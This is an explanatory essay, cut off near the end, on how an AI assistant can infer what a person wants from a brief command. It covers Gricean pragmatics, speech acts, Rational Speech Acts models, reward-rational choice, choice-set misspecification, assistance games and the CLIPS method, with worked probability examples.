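# What a Command Tells an AI Assistant About What the Person Wants

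## What does a command say, and what does it leave to the listener?

An AI assistant is a program, sometimes with a robot body, that acts on requests people make in ordinary language. Most requests are short. Someone who types "book us somewhere for Friday" has in mind a number of guests, a price, a part of town, and probably a restaurant or two to avoid, but mentions none of them. The assistant has to supply these missing details. In the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers of language studied how human listeners do this, and cognitive scientists and computer scientists have since restated much of their work in terms of probability.

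### Five things in one request

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated household in which a person puts three plates on the dinner table and then says to a helper, "Could you get the forks and knives?" That request involves five things, and most confusion about what it reveals comes from failing to distinguish them.

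| Term | Meaning | At the dinner table |
|---|---|---|
| Utterance | The words the person says or types | "Could you get the forks and knives?" |
| Command | The request that the utterance expresses: actions to do, with any stated properties of the objects | The helper brings forks and knives |
| Goal | The end state the person wants to reach | A table laid for three |
| Intended policy | What the person wants done in each situation that may arise, by the assistant and by themselves | The helper brings three of each while the person fetches glasses; if a fork is dirty, the helper takes another |
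| Reward function | A rule that scores outcomes or actions by how much the person values them | A laid table scores high, delay costs a little, a broken heirloom costs a lot |

(The plates and the words come from the simulated household. The glasses, the dirty fork and the heirloom are additions for illustration.)

People can word the same command in many ways, and some wordings leave out part of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote pairs of commands and utterances to show a language model how people phrase things. In one pair, the command has the helper unlock a particular door with a particular key, but the matching utterance is "Can you unlock the door for me?", which doesn't mention the key. The listener has to work out from the words which door and which key are meant. Linking words to particular objects, actions or courses of action is called grounding. Even a plain sentence needs some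 grounding. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gives the example "He is in the grip of a vice". A hearer who knows English but nothing about the circumstances cannot tell who "he" is, or whether he has a bad habit or a trapped hand.

Commands differ from goals because the same errand can serve many goals. Someone who asks for forks and knives may be setting the dinner table, packing a picnic basket or loading the dishwasher. A goal specifies only the end result. In the formal model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a goal is a set of final states, any of which satisfies it, while a policy assigns probabilities to what the person and the helper do in each state they might reach. Many policies can therefore end with the same laid table.

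A command gives the least direct information about the reward function, which represents what the person values. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) treats an instruction as a partial policy, one that picks out an action for only some situations. In its mushroom-picking example, an instruction to pick the spotted red mushroom is all a learner needs at a patch where one grows, but a learner who has only that instruction picks at random at a patch without one. A description, such as "blue mushrooms are bad", helps at every patch because it gives part of the reward function. The request for cutlery is an instruction in this sense. The helper has to work out anything it implies about what the person values, and more than one reward function may fit.

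A command is underspecified when it fits more than one course of action, even given the available context. A request for forks that doesn't include a number may still leave little doubt about how many to bring if three plates are in view.

### Why people leave things out

Grice explained omissions by treating talk as a joint activity. According to his cooperative principle, people make the contribution that the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. Under his maxims of quantity, a speaker should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. Under his maxims of manner, a speaker should be brief and orderly and avoid obscurity and ambiguity. The remaining maxims concern truth and relevance. Grice framed the scheme as if people talked only to exchange information, but said it needed widening to cover directing what others do. His illustrations already went beyond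 exchanging information. For example, if someone helping to mend a car sees that the job needs four screws, they should hand over four, "rather than two or six".

By these standards, the request for forks and knives is good. "Please bring three forks and three knives from the drawer to this table" would take longer and add almost nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly say that long utterances take more effort, so a speaker summarises the plan by naming a few salient actions, meaning actions that both sides regard as worth mentioning.

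But an omission can mean either "you know this already" or "I don't want this", and the words of a command don't show which. This matters a good deal for assistants. The person at the table left out the number of forks and didn't mention spoons. The helper should fill in the number, since the plates make it obvious and a considerate speaker doesn't state the obvious. The helper should probably not bring spoons, since a considerate speaker who wanted them would have said so. The first inference relies on the maxim against saying too much, and the second on the maxim against saying too little. Grice had doubts about the first maxim, and thought that overinformative speech might merely waste time. But he also allowed that extra detail can mislead, because hearers look for its point.

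A literal listener uses only the conventional meaning of the words, so when asked for forks and knives it brings some of each, in any quantity. A pragmatic listener also considers why the person chose these words in this situation, and infers that they want three of each and no spoons. These inferences let it learn more from the request, but they also expose it to mistakes the literal listener cannot make. If the person forgot to mention the spoons, they have broken one of Grice's maxims without giving any sign of it, and Grice noted that such quiet violations are liable to mislead.

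These inferences also vary in strength. Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, describe an utterance as partial evidence from which the listener infers an intention. Peter offers Mary coffee, and she replies that she doesn't want energizing drinks at this time of day. Peter can be nearly sure that she is refusing coffee. She would probably refuse cola too, but he can't tell whether she would refuse peppermint tea. Before he offers her something else, he has to decide how far to trust each inference.

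People who talk to chatbots seem to be leaving more to this sort of inference. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. About 98 percent of the prompts asked for something. Among those that asked for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9 to 48.0 percent. In the rest, the user might paste in an essay and leave the chatbot to guess that it needs editing. Some of the fall comes from follow-up messages such as "Continue", but the share also fell among opening prompts, from 67.6 to 55.4 percent. The sample consists of English conversations that users chose to share publicly, and the user base grew enormously between the two dates, so the fall may reflect a change in who uses ChatGPT as much as a change in how people write prompts.

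### Asking is not reporting

Bayesian models treat a command as evidence, and Austin's (1962) *How to Do Things with Words* helps clarify what kind. Austin argued that some utterances perform an act. A person who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, and the sentence is neither true nor false. Austin complained that philosophers had long overlooked such cases by assuming that every utterance states something, truly or falsely.

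The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* compares "Shut the door!" with "The door is shut". Both have the same content, that the door is shut, but they differ in force, which is what the speaker is doing with that content. Wording does not always determine the force, so a listener has to recognise a command before interpreting it. "You'll be more punctual in the future" could be a prediction, a command or a threat, and "Could you get the forks and knives?" has the form of a question about the listener's abilities even when it is a request.

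In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle classed commands as directives, which are attempts by a speaker to get a hearer to do something, from a mild suggestion to fierce insistence. (A command in the sense of the table above can be polite.) He separated directives from statements by their direction of fit, meaning that a statement has to match the world, while a directive is meant to get the hearer to make the world match the words. He explained this with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down whatever he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical. If the detective finds that he wrote "bacon" when the man took pork chops, he can fix the mistake by correcting his list. If the man was supposed to buy bacon and comes home with pork chops, changing the list won't fix the mistake.

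A request for forks expresses a want rather than describing one. Searle held that anyone who orders or requests an action expresses a desire for it, even if they have no such desire. Austin made a related point about promises. He refused to treat them as reports of an inward act, since a promise made in bad faith is still a promise. In the same way, a person can give a valid command without wanting the result, perhaps because they are testing the helper or passing on somebody else's wishes. Concluding that someone wants forks on the table because they asked for them is therefore an inference, though usually a safe one.

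### From words to probabilities

Bayes' rule is the standard way to handle an inference of that kind. The listener starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and ends with a posterior, the probability afterwards:

P(goal | utterance) = P(utterance | goal) × P(goal) / P(utterance)

The speaker model, P(utterance | goal), is the listener's assumption about what a person with a given goal would say, and how often.

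Suppose the helper thinks dinner is either a main course alone or soup and a main course, which would also need spoons. Before the person speaks, the helper gives each a probability of 0.5. It assumes that someone planning only a main course asks for "the forks and knives" 80 percent of the time, and that someone planning soup asks for them that way 20 percent of the time and otherwise mentions spoons. When the person asks for the forks and knives, the helper multiplies each prior by the speaker model, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the main course alone and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for soup and a main course. Dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2.

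The probabilities in that calculation changed only because the person didn't mention spoons, and the helper could learn from that omission only because it assumed the person might have said "the forks, knives and spoons". The choice set is the collection of utterances the listener thinks the person could have used instead. If this household says "forks and knives" for cutlery of every kind, the two likelihoods are equal and the probabilities stay at 0.5.

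*Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information* (Finn and Lizier, 2018) uses a measure from the early years of information theory that can show how much the helper learned. The information that one event provides about another is the logarithm of the second event's posterior probability divided by its prior. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and one bit means that the probability has doubled. For the main course alone, the request raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, so it provides log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits, compared with exactly one bit if it had made the helper certain.

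For soup, the same calculation gives log₂(0.2/0.5), about −1.32 bits. If the person was planning soup, the request lowered the probability of the truth, and Finn and Lizier call such evidence misinformative. This can happen even when the listener's model of the speaker is accurate, because one in five dinners that follow this request will still include soup. The average over both cases is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, about 0.28 bits, and this average is provably never negative.

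### Amount and reliability

That guarantee holds only if the probabilities are right. Suppose the helper keeps its 80 and 20 percent, but this particular person asks for "the forks and knives" equally often whether or not there is soup. The request then carries no information about soup. The helper still moves to 0.8, and soup turns up half the time. Its average change in log-probability for the true goal is now (0.68 − 1.32)/2, or −0.32 bits, so it would have judged whether there was soup better by ignoring the request.

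A more confident helper might use likelihoods of 99 and 1 percent. The request then moves it to 0.99, a gain of almost one bit for the main course alone. Measured by amount, this helper has learned more, but with the same person speaking, its average is −2.3 bits.

The amount of information in a command is therefore distinct from its reliability. The amount is how far the command shifts the listener's probabilities. Reliability is how well the shifted probabilities match what people turn out to want. When the helper assigns an outcome a probability of 0.8, for example, the person should want that outcome about 80 percent of the time. A poor prior can spoil the match, but the speaker model turns words into probabilities, and Sumers and colleagues state that a listener with a wrong model of the speaker will draw wrong inferences. Speakers can also change. If users are naming less of what they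 want, as Šekrst and Karlić suggest, an assistant built around the fuller prompts of 2023 would too often assume that people don't want what they leave out.

As soon as a command arrives, an assistant can use its own numbers to calculate how much the command tells it about what the person wants. It can't use those numbers to determine how reliable its conclusions are, because that requires somebody to check them against what people actually wanted.

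## How can a command be treated as evidence about what someone values?

To learn anything beyond the literal meaning of "Could you get the forks and knives?", a helper needs a speaker model, which gives the probability that a person with a particular goal would use a particular phrase. In principle the helper could estimate these probabilities by counting how often people with each goal use each phrase, but for most commands nobody has that data. Researchers therefore usually assume that people tend to pick the words that best serve their purpose. In the Rational Speech Acts model, that purpose is to be understood, while in reward-rational choice it is to get a good outcome.

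### How "some" comes to mean "not all"

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, put forward the Rational Speech Acts model, or RSA. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out its three layers, with u for the utterance and s for the state of the world:

Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ truth(u, s) × P(s)

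Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) × P(s)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so each line gives relative weights, and dividing them by their total turns them into probabilities. The literal listener discards every state in which the utterance is false (truth is 1 or 0) and keeps its prior weights for the rest. The speaker favours utterances that would lead this literal listener to the true state, with a penalty C(u) for the effort of saying them. The number α sets how strongly the speaker favours the better options. At zero the speaker picks at random, and at very high values it almost always picks the best one. The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule, using this speaker as its speaker model.

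Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, used RSA to explain why "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are. Suppose there are three apples, and the speaker has seen them all and can say "none", "some" or "all". "Some" is literally true of one, two or three red apples, so with equal priors the literal listener gives each a probability of 1/3. "All" is true only of three. With α set to 1 and effort ignored, a speaker who sees three red apples gives "all" a weight of 1 and "some" a weight of 1/3, and so says "some" a quarter of the time. If one or two are red, the speaker always says "some", the only true option. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives one, two and three red apples weights of 1, 1 and 1/4. The probability that all three are red is 0.25/2.25, or 1/9, down from the literal listener's 1/3.

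A request for an object works in the same way. In an example from Scontras and colleagues, a speaker uses one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. "Blue" fits two of the objects, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", so the pragmatic listener gives the blue square a probability of 0.6. A strong enough prior in favour of the circle would make the circle more probable instead.

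RSA also predicts when the inference should disappear. Goodman and Stuhlmüller told 50 participants about people such as Laura, who receives three letters of a kind that almost always contain checks. Laura reports how many she has looked at and says that some of the letters have checks inside. Participants divided $100 in bets among the possible numbers of checks. They bet less on three checks than on two when Laura had looked at all three letters. Participants who judged her knowledge as the experimenters intended didn't do this when she had looked at only one or two. The same should hold for commands. If someone else is cooking and the person laying the table hasn't heard whether there will be soup, their not mentioning spoons isn't evidence that there won't be any soup.

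### From single words to sequences of instructions

*Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) extended this kind of reasoning from choosing among three objects to carrying out commands that take many steps. In one dataset, SAIL, people had written directions through virtual hallways with patterned floors and a few pieces of furniture. One direction reads "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". An ordinary instruction-following program passed the two objects and kept going. The pragmatic version stopped earlier, because a person describing the longer route would more likely have written "go to the sofa".

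The researchers trained one set of neural networks to turn directions into actions (the base listener) and another to turn actions into directions (the base speaker). There were too many possible routes to check them all, so the base listener proposed up to 40. The base speaker then scored each one by how likely a person describing that route would be to write the given directions, and the system chose the route with the best weighted combination of this score and the base listener's own. They used the same procedure on three other tasks, in which instructions change the contents of beakers (Alchemy), move coloured figures (Scene) or rearrange abstract shapes (Tangrams).

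| Task | Base listener, % correct | Pragmatic listener, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL, one sentence | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| SAIL, whole route | 24.8 | 34.1 |
| Alchemy | 69.7 | 72.0 |
| Scene | 70.9 | 72.7 |
| Tangrams | 69.6 | 69.6 |

A trial counted as correct if the system reached the final state the instructions described. The gains are real but mostly small, except on whole routes, where one misread sentence can spoil everything after it. Even there, the pragmatic listener failed about two times in three. Fried and colleagues also checked whether the gains came only from using more networks. Ten listeners combined with ten speakers beat twenty listeners on all four tasks, by 71.6 to 68.5 percent on single SAIL sentences and by half a percentage point on Tangrams.

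Pragmatic reasoning helped the system far more in writing instructions than in following them. On samples of 50 action sequences, people correctly followed 29.3 percent of the base speaker's Alchemy instructions and 75.3 percent of those from a speaker that checked each draft against a simulated listener. A likely reason is that the people who wrote the original instructions had already considered their readers, which left less ambiguity for a pragmatic listener to resolve.

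This listener doesn't need a list of things the person might have said instead, because a trained speaker network assigns some probability to every possible sentence. Training that network requires a large collection of human instructions paired with the right actions, from the same kind of environment. The system also infers only which route the person meant, not why they wanted it, so it has no basis for choosing another when that route is blocked.

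### Commands as choices

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes that a robot should treat almost anything a person does to guide it as a choice from a set of options, made more or less well in pursuit of what the person values. Switching the robot off is a choice, since the person could have left it running, and so is giving a command.

The robot needs to know which options the person chose from, and how each option translates into behaviour. The second part is the harder one for language, because a reward function scores trajectories (complete courses of action from start to finish) and a sentence isn't a trajectory. Jeon and colleagues use a grounding function to bridge the gap. For a command c, let G(c) be the set of trajectories that satisfy it. The grounding function maps c to the uniform distribution over G(c), meaning that each of those trajectories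 gets the same probability. The value of a command is then the average reward of the trajectories that satisfy it, and a person with reward function r chooses from the choice set C as follows:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × average reward of c) / sum of exp(β × average reward of c′) over every c′ in C

The number β has the same role as α in RSA. The robot applies Bayes' rule to this formula to get a posterior over reward functions.

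In an invented example, an assistant can cross a rug to reach a door (route A), go round the rug to the door (route B) or stay put (route C). The person giving the command either wants to protect the rug or is in a hurry, and the assistant considers the two equally likely. The first three rows give the reward each kind of person gets from each route, and the last two give the average reward over the routes that satisfy each command.

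| | Rug-protector | Hurried person |
|---|---|---|
| Route A, across the rug | 0 | 2 |
| Route B, round the rug | 2 | 1 |
| Route C, stay put | 1 | 0 |
| "Go to the door" (A or B) | 1 | 1.5 |
| "Keep off the rug" (B or C) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With β = 1, the rug-protector says "go to the door" with probability e¹/(e¹ + e^1.5), or about 0.38. For the hurried person the figure is e^1.5/(e^1.5 + e^0.5), or about 0.73. When the assistant hears "go to the door", its probability that it is dealing with a rug-protector falls from 0.5 to 0.38/(0.38 + 0.73), which is about 0.34. The person said nothing about the rug, and the assistant has taken that silence as a sign that they care less about it. (Whether such a conclusion should outlast the errand is a separate matter.)

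Jeon and colleagues describe their treatment of language as equivalent to RSA. Both models have a speaker who weighs the available utterances by their effect on a literal listener, but the usual RSA speaker wants the listener to form a correct belief, while theirs wants a good result. In the example, the hurried person says "keep off the rug" 27 percent of the time, although it rules out their favourite route, A. An RSA speaker trying to convey route A would never say it, because it is false of that route. Real speakers probably fall somewhere in between. In an experiment by Sumers and colleagues, people advising imaginary tourists on which mushrooms to pick regularly chose a true description over an exaggerated one that would have steered the tourist to a higher reward.

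The result also depends on β. At β = 3, the probability of a rug-protector falls to 0.16. It approaches zero as β grows without limit, because a perfectly consistent rug-protector would always have said "keep off the rug". Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so an assistant can't determine one without fixing the scale of the other. Schwarz, in *RSA models of scalar implicature*, objects similarly to fitting α to people's behaviour, which "looks terribly dodgy" to him because it seems to presuppose independent knowledge of how much people value things. Scontras and colleagues concede that α generally has no direct interpretation and report that most RSA models set it somewhere between 0 and 20.

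### The choice set nobody observes

An assistant could at least estimate β from a person's past behaviour. The choice set is harder to estimate because it includes commands the person didn't give. Suppose the person in the example could also have said "go round the rug to the door", which only route B satisfies. That command would suit a rug-protector very well, so the fact that the person didn't use it lowers the probability that they are a rug-protector from 0.34 to about 0.27.

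That looks like a small change, but it alters what the assistant should do. Route A has the higher expected reward whenever the probability of a rug-protector is below 1/3. At 0.34 the assistant should go round the rug, by a hair, and at 0.27 it should walk straight across. Other choice sets give other answers:

| What else the person could have said | Probability of a rug-protector | Best route |
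|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | Round the rug |
| "Keep off the rug" | 0.34 | Round the rug |
| "Keep off the rug" or "go round the rug to the door" | 0.27 | Across the rug |
| "Keep off the rug" or "cut across the rug to the door" | 0.50 | Round the rug |
| "Cut across the rug to the door" | 0.66 | Round the rug |

In every row, the person says "go to the door", and the two sets of values and β are the same. The command is evidence against the person wanting to protect the rug, evidence for it, or neither, depending on what the assistant imagines they might have said instead.

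Linguists encountered this problem well before roboticists did. In the apple example, "some" suggested "not all" because the speaker could have said "all". But the speaker could also have said "some but not all". If that phrase joins the choice set with no penalty for effort, the probability that all three apples are red rises from 1/9 to 0.24, and most of the inference is lost. Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, explain that RSA can avoid this by penalizing phrases that take more effort to say. A speaker then has more reason to avoid a long phrase, so the listener can infer less from its absence.

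That repair has a side effect when the listener already has strong expectations. Suppose Peter goes nearly everywhere with Mary. If someone asks which of their friends came to a party and hears "Mary did", people infer that Peter stayed away. The basic RSA model can predict the reverse, that the answer makes Peter's presence even more likely than the couple's habits suggest, because "Mary" becomes a shorter way to say "Mary and Peter". Cremers and colleagues looked for this reading in an experiment and found no sign of it. The best-fitting models built the "only Mary" reading into the meaning of the sentence instead of deriving it from the speaker's choices. An assistant that knows a household's habits will have many strong expectations of this kind, so it will often be in a situation where the basic model is least trustworthy.

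People manage to do this, though the strength of their inferences varies a great deal. Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, drew on earlier experiments in which everyone took "sometimes" to imply "not always" but only 4 percent took "ugly" to imply "not hideous". They used language models to estimate how strongly a listener would expect the stronger word as an alternative. People drew the inference more often when the stronger word was more expected. Across different pairs of words, this pattern held reliably only when the researchers pooled words with similar meanings, which suggests that listeners consider the ideas the speaker might have expressed more than the exact words. If so, an assistant has to judge how likely it is that the rug crossed the person's mind, and doesn't have to guess every phrase about it that they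 could have used.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's choice set, the options they were choosing from. One of its examples is a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper packet beside them. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more. In the experiments, simulated people showed a robot a path across a grid containing lava, and the robot inferred their reward function using the wrong choice set. In the median case the mistake caused no loss, because the robot's plan didn't change. The average loss was largest when the person and the robot's model of them each had options the other lacked and the best option existed only in the robot's model. That loss was about 2.1 units of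 reward, slightly more than the 2 units for reaching the goal. The worst single loss was 24.7 units. Such losses can arise when the person picks the best of a few bad paths and the robot, thinking they had only better ones to choose from, concludes that they like long paths through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, since adding options the person lacked did little harm when the person's own set already contained the best one. Their demonstrations used randomly generated choice sets, so the advice may not apply to language. A person could in theory have said a practically unlimited number of sentences, almost none of which will have occurred to them. In the rug example, an assistant that includes "go round the rug to the door" in the choice set of a person who never thought of it ends up walking across the rug.

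### What the uniform grounding assumes

Even with the right choice set, the numbers depend on the value the model assigns to a command. "Go to the door" was worth 1 to the rug-protector because the uniform grounding averages a route they like (2) with one they hate (0), as if the assistant would choose by tossing a coin. Hardly anyone gives a command with that in mind, since people usually expect the listener to use some sense.

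Unger and Buschmeier argue that the speaker in RSA, who chooses words for a literal listener, is naive and would suit only a language in which literal meaning is all there is. Defenders can reply, as Scontras and colleagues do, that RSA describes the problem speakers and listeners solve, not the mental steps they take. This reply works better for RSA as a theory of the mind than for an assistant that uses it, because the assistant's probabilities still depend on what the literal listener would do, however people actually think.

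They also depend on how the modeler counts the routes. Suppose the assistant can go round the rug on the left or the right, and neither person minds which. If the model treats these as two routes instead of one, "go to the door" covers three routes, two of which avoid the rug. With β = 1 and the original two commands, the probability of a rug-protector after "go to the door" is then 0.39 instead of 0.34, although nothing about the people or their words has changed. A real room has thousands of paths to the door, and the command's average reward depends mostly on the pointless ones, because they are the majority.

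Jeon and colleagues allow other distributions, and a listener could instead suppose that a command names a few salient actions from a plan the person already has in mind. The uniform grounding includes no such plan and gives equal weight to every course of action that satisfies the words, so a path that circles the room twice before reaching the door counts as much as the direct one.

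## How can an assistant infer a plan from the few actions a command mentions?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose simulated household included the request for forks and knives, built an assistant that starts from such a plan. They call their method cooperative language-guided inverse plan search, or CLIPS. Inverse planning means working out a person's goal by finding the one that would make their behaviour sensible. Someone who walks past a red key to pick up a blue one probably wants something behind a blue door. CLIPS extends this to speech by inferring which plans a person's words might partly summarise.

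The simplest examples come from a maze game called Doors, Keys & Gems. A person wants one of four coloured gems, which are often behind locked doors. Each key opens one door of the same colour and then disappears. A robot assistant can fetch keys, hand them over and unlock doors, but it can't pick up gems. If the person says "Can you pass me the red key?" and the maze contains three red keys, the robot has to work out which one they mean and whether the person will need anything else.

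### A game in which one player knows the goal

This setting is a version of an assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined as a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, set by what the human values, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over reward functions and learns from what the human does. Its job is to serve the human's preferences, so a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that this person wants coffee, but shouldn't start wanting coffee itself.

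Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If they ignored the robot, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would learn only that they prefer paperclips, perhaps strongly, and would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but the robot infers that they hardly care which they get and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

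The person's best action therefore depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's best interpretation depends on what the person is trying to convey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information. This is much simpler, but still very hard to solve. Researchers have since looked for special cases that are easier to solve. For example, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a version in which the person's preferences change over time.

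Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty by fixing a model of the person in advance and computing how an assistant should respond to someone who fits it. They argue that an exact solution would also require assuming that people have more strategic skill than they may have. But with a fixed model, the assistant can only be as good as its model of the person.

### One plan for two

In that model, the person plans for both parties at once, an idea that comes from research on how people cooperate. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes collaborators who each imagine a single "we" with its own beliefs, desires and intentions. Each then asks what we want, instead of reasoning about what you think I think you want. The "we" exists only in their heads, and their versions may differ slightly.

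A person in CLIPS has a goal from a fixed list, and the assistant initially considers every goal on the list equally likely. For that goal, the person computes a joint policy, which covers their own actions and the assistant's:

P(person's action, assistant's action | state) ∝ exp(−β × Q)

Q is the estimated effort of reaching the goal if the pair start with these two actions, so ways of reaching the goal that take less effort are more probable. As in reward-rational choice, β sets how consistently the person prefers the better options. The assistant doesn't know β, so it spreads its probability over 33 values from 1/8 to 32 and updates those probabilities as it watches. If the person takes a few pointless steps, the assistant will judge them to be a less careful planner and draw weaker conclusions from each of their movements.

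The person follows their half of the policy and expects the assistant to follow the other half. But the assistant doesn't know the goal, so it doesn't know its half of the policy, which gives the person a reason to speak.

### From a plan to a sentence

CLIPS represents speaking as a series of steps:

1. At each turn, the person decides with a fixed probability to say something.
2. They run the joint policy forward a set number of turns, which gives a list of planned actions for both parties.
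3. They keep only the salient actions. In the maze, picking up a key, handing it over and unlocking a door all count as salient, while walking doesn't.
4. They choose a random subset of the salient actions, with at most K members. This subset is the command.
5. They put the command into words.

A command can include the speaker's own actions. In one example, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues paired the utterance "I'm getting the blue key, can you open the green door?" with a command in which the speaker picks up a blue key and the assistant unlocks a green door.

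A language model handles only the last step, and it doesn't write anything. Given a candidate command and some example pairs, it supplies the probability that a person would express that command in exactly the words the assistant heard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used older models from OpenAI, curie and davinci-002, that had no training in following instructions, because such training tends to make a model's probabilities too extreme. (OpenAI shut down curie in January 2024, so nobody can now reproduce the maze results exactly.)

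The assistant never observes the command itself, only the words. To find how well a plan explains them, it adds up the contributions of every command the plan could have produced:

P(words | plan) = sum over commands c of P(words | c) × P(c | plan)

The sum includes every door and key that "Can you unlock the door for me?" might refer to, each weighted by its probability, so the assistant doesn't have to choose one interpretation before inferring goals.

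This speaker model handles two of the problems with uniform grounding. A path that circles the room twice has almost no influence, because the person's policy rarely includes it and a command wouldn't mention the walking anyway. The model also defines the choice set, or what the person could have said instead, as any other small subset of the salient actions in their plan. Whether that choice set is right depends on how well the researchers have identified what people think is worth mentioning.

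### Working backwards with two keys

The assistant keeps a weight for each combination of goal and plan, starting at the prior. Each time the person speaks or acts, the assistant multiplies each weight by the probability of those words, P(words | plan), or of that action under the plan. It then rescales the weights to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule applied one observation at a time. With only a few goals, the assistant can check all of them, so its answer is exact for the model it uses.

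In an invented, much simplified example, goal A needs a red key and a blue key, and goal B needs only the red key. The assistant gives each goal a probability of 0.5. It assumes that the person is equally likely to name any non-empty subset of the keys they need, and that the words always match the command.

| What the person says | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|
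| "Get the red key" | 1/3 | 1 |
| "Get the blue key" | 1/3 | 0 |
| "Get the red key and the blue key" | 1/3 | 0 |

When the person says "Get the red key", the weights are 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6 for A and 0.5 × 1 = 1/2 for B. The weights add up to 2/3, so the probability of A is 1/6 divided by 2/3, or 1/4. It has fallen from 0.5 because a person with goal A could have said two other things.

Next, the person takes a step, perhaps towards a blue door, that is four times as likely under A as under B. The weights become 1/4 × 4 = 1 for A and 3/4 × 1 = 3/4 for B, so the probability of A rises to 1/1.75, or about 0.57. The assistant can now infer that the person probably needs a key they didn't mention.

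### Acting before the goal is certain

CLIPS chooses the assistant's next action by considering all the possible goals, not just the most likely one. For each available action, it calculates the cost of reaching each goal after that action and averages these costs, weighted by the goals' current probabilities. It then picks the action with the lowest average.

Suppose that in the two-key example a missing key carries a penalty of 4, because somebody has to go back for it, and a needless key carries a penalty of 1. When the probability of A is 0.57, fetching only the red key has an expected penalty of 0.57 × 4, or about 2.3. Fetching both has an expected penalty of 0.43 × 1, or 0.43, so the assistant fetches both.

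The assistant would have fetched both keys even without seeing the step. When the probability of A was only 1/4, the expected penalty was 1.00 for bringing the red key alone and 0.75 for bringing both. With these penalties, the assistant brings the blue key whenever the probability of A is above 1/5, so it can bring something it thinks the person probably doesn't need. If both mistakes had a penalty of 1, the threshold would be 1/2, and seeing the step would have changed what the assistant did. An observer who saw only that it brought two keys couldn't tell whether it was fairly sure about the goal or just guarding against the worse mistake.

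One of the maze problems shows why averaging over possible goals is better than acting on just one. The person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and the maze has two. One is on the most efficient route to the most likely gem, but opening it puts another likely gem out of reach. CLIPS opens the other door, which leads to both gems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried a version that picks a goal at random according to the probabilities and follows the plan for that goal. It opened the riskier door 66 percent of the time.

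The averaging rule simplifies the problem by scoring each action as if the assistant will know the goal from the next step onwards. It therefore gives no value to learning more about the goal, so CLIPS never asks a question.

### Why an assistant shouldn't learn from its own idleness

The assistant observes its own actions as well as the person's, and a joint policy assigns probabilities to both. An outside observer would be right to use both as evidence about the goal. If both members of a team know what they are doing, the assistant's actions reveal the team's goal as well as the person's do.

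It would be a mistake for the assistant to treat its own inaction as evidence of what the person wants. Suppose that one goal requires its help and another doesn't. In this invented example, the assistant stands still on 20 percent of turns under the plan for the first goal and on 90 percent under the plan for the second. It starts by giving each goal a probability of 0.5, then stands still for three turns because it doesn't yet know what to do. If it counts those turns as evidence, the probability of the first goal falls to 0.2³/(0.2³ + 0.9³), or about 0.01. It is now almost certain that the person doesn't want help, only because it hasn't helped yet. It will then keep standing still and become more certain with each turn.

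The error is to treat the assistant's behaviour as if the person's goal had caused it. The person chose their own actions knowing the goal, so those actions carry information about it. The assistant chose its actions without knowing the goal, so they carry none beyond what it had already learned. In the language of causal inference, the assistant's actions are interventions: it set them itself, and this cuts the link that would otherwise run from the goal to the action. The two ways of updating differ in one factor:

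Outside observer: weight × P(person's action, assistant's action | state, plan)

A: weight × P(person's action | state, plan)

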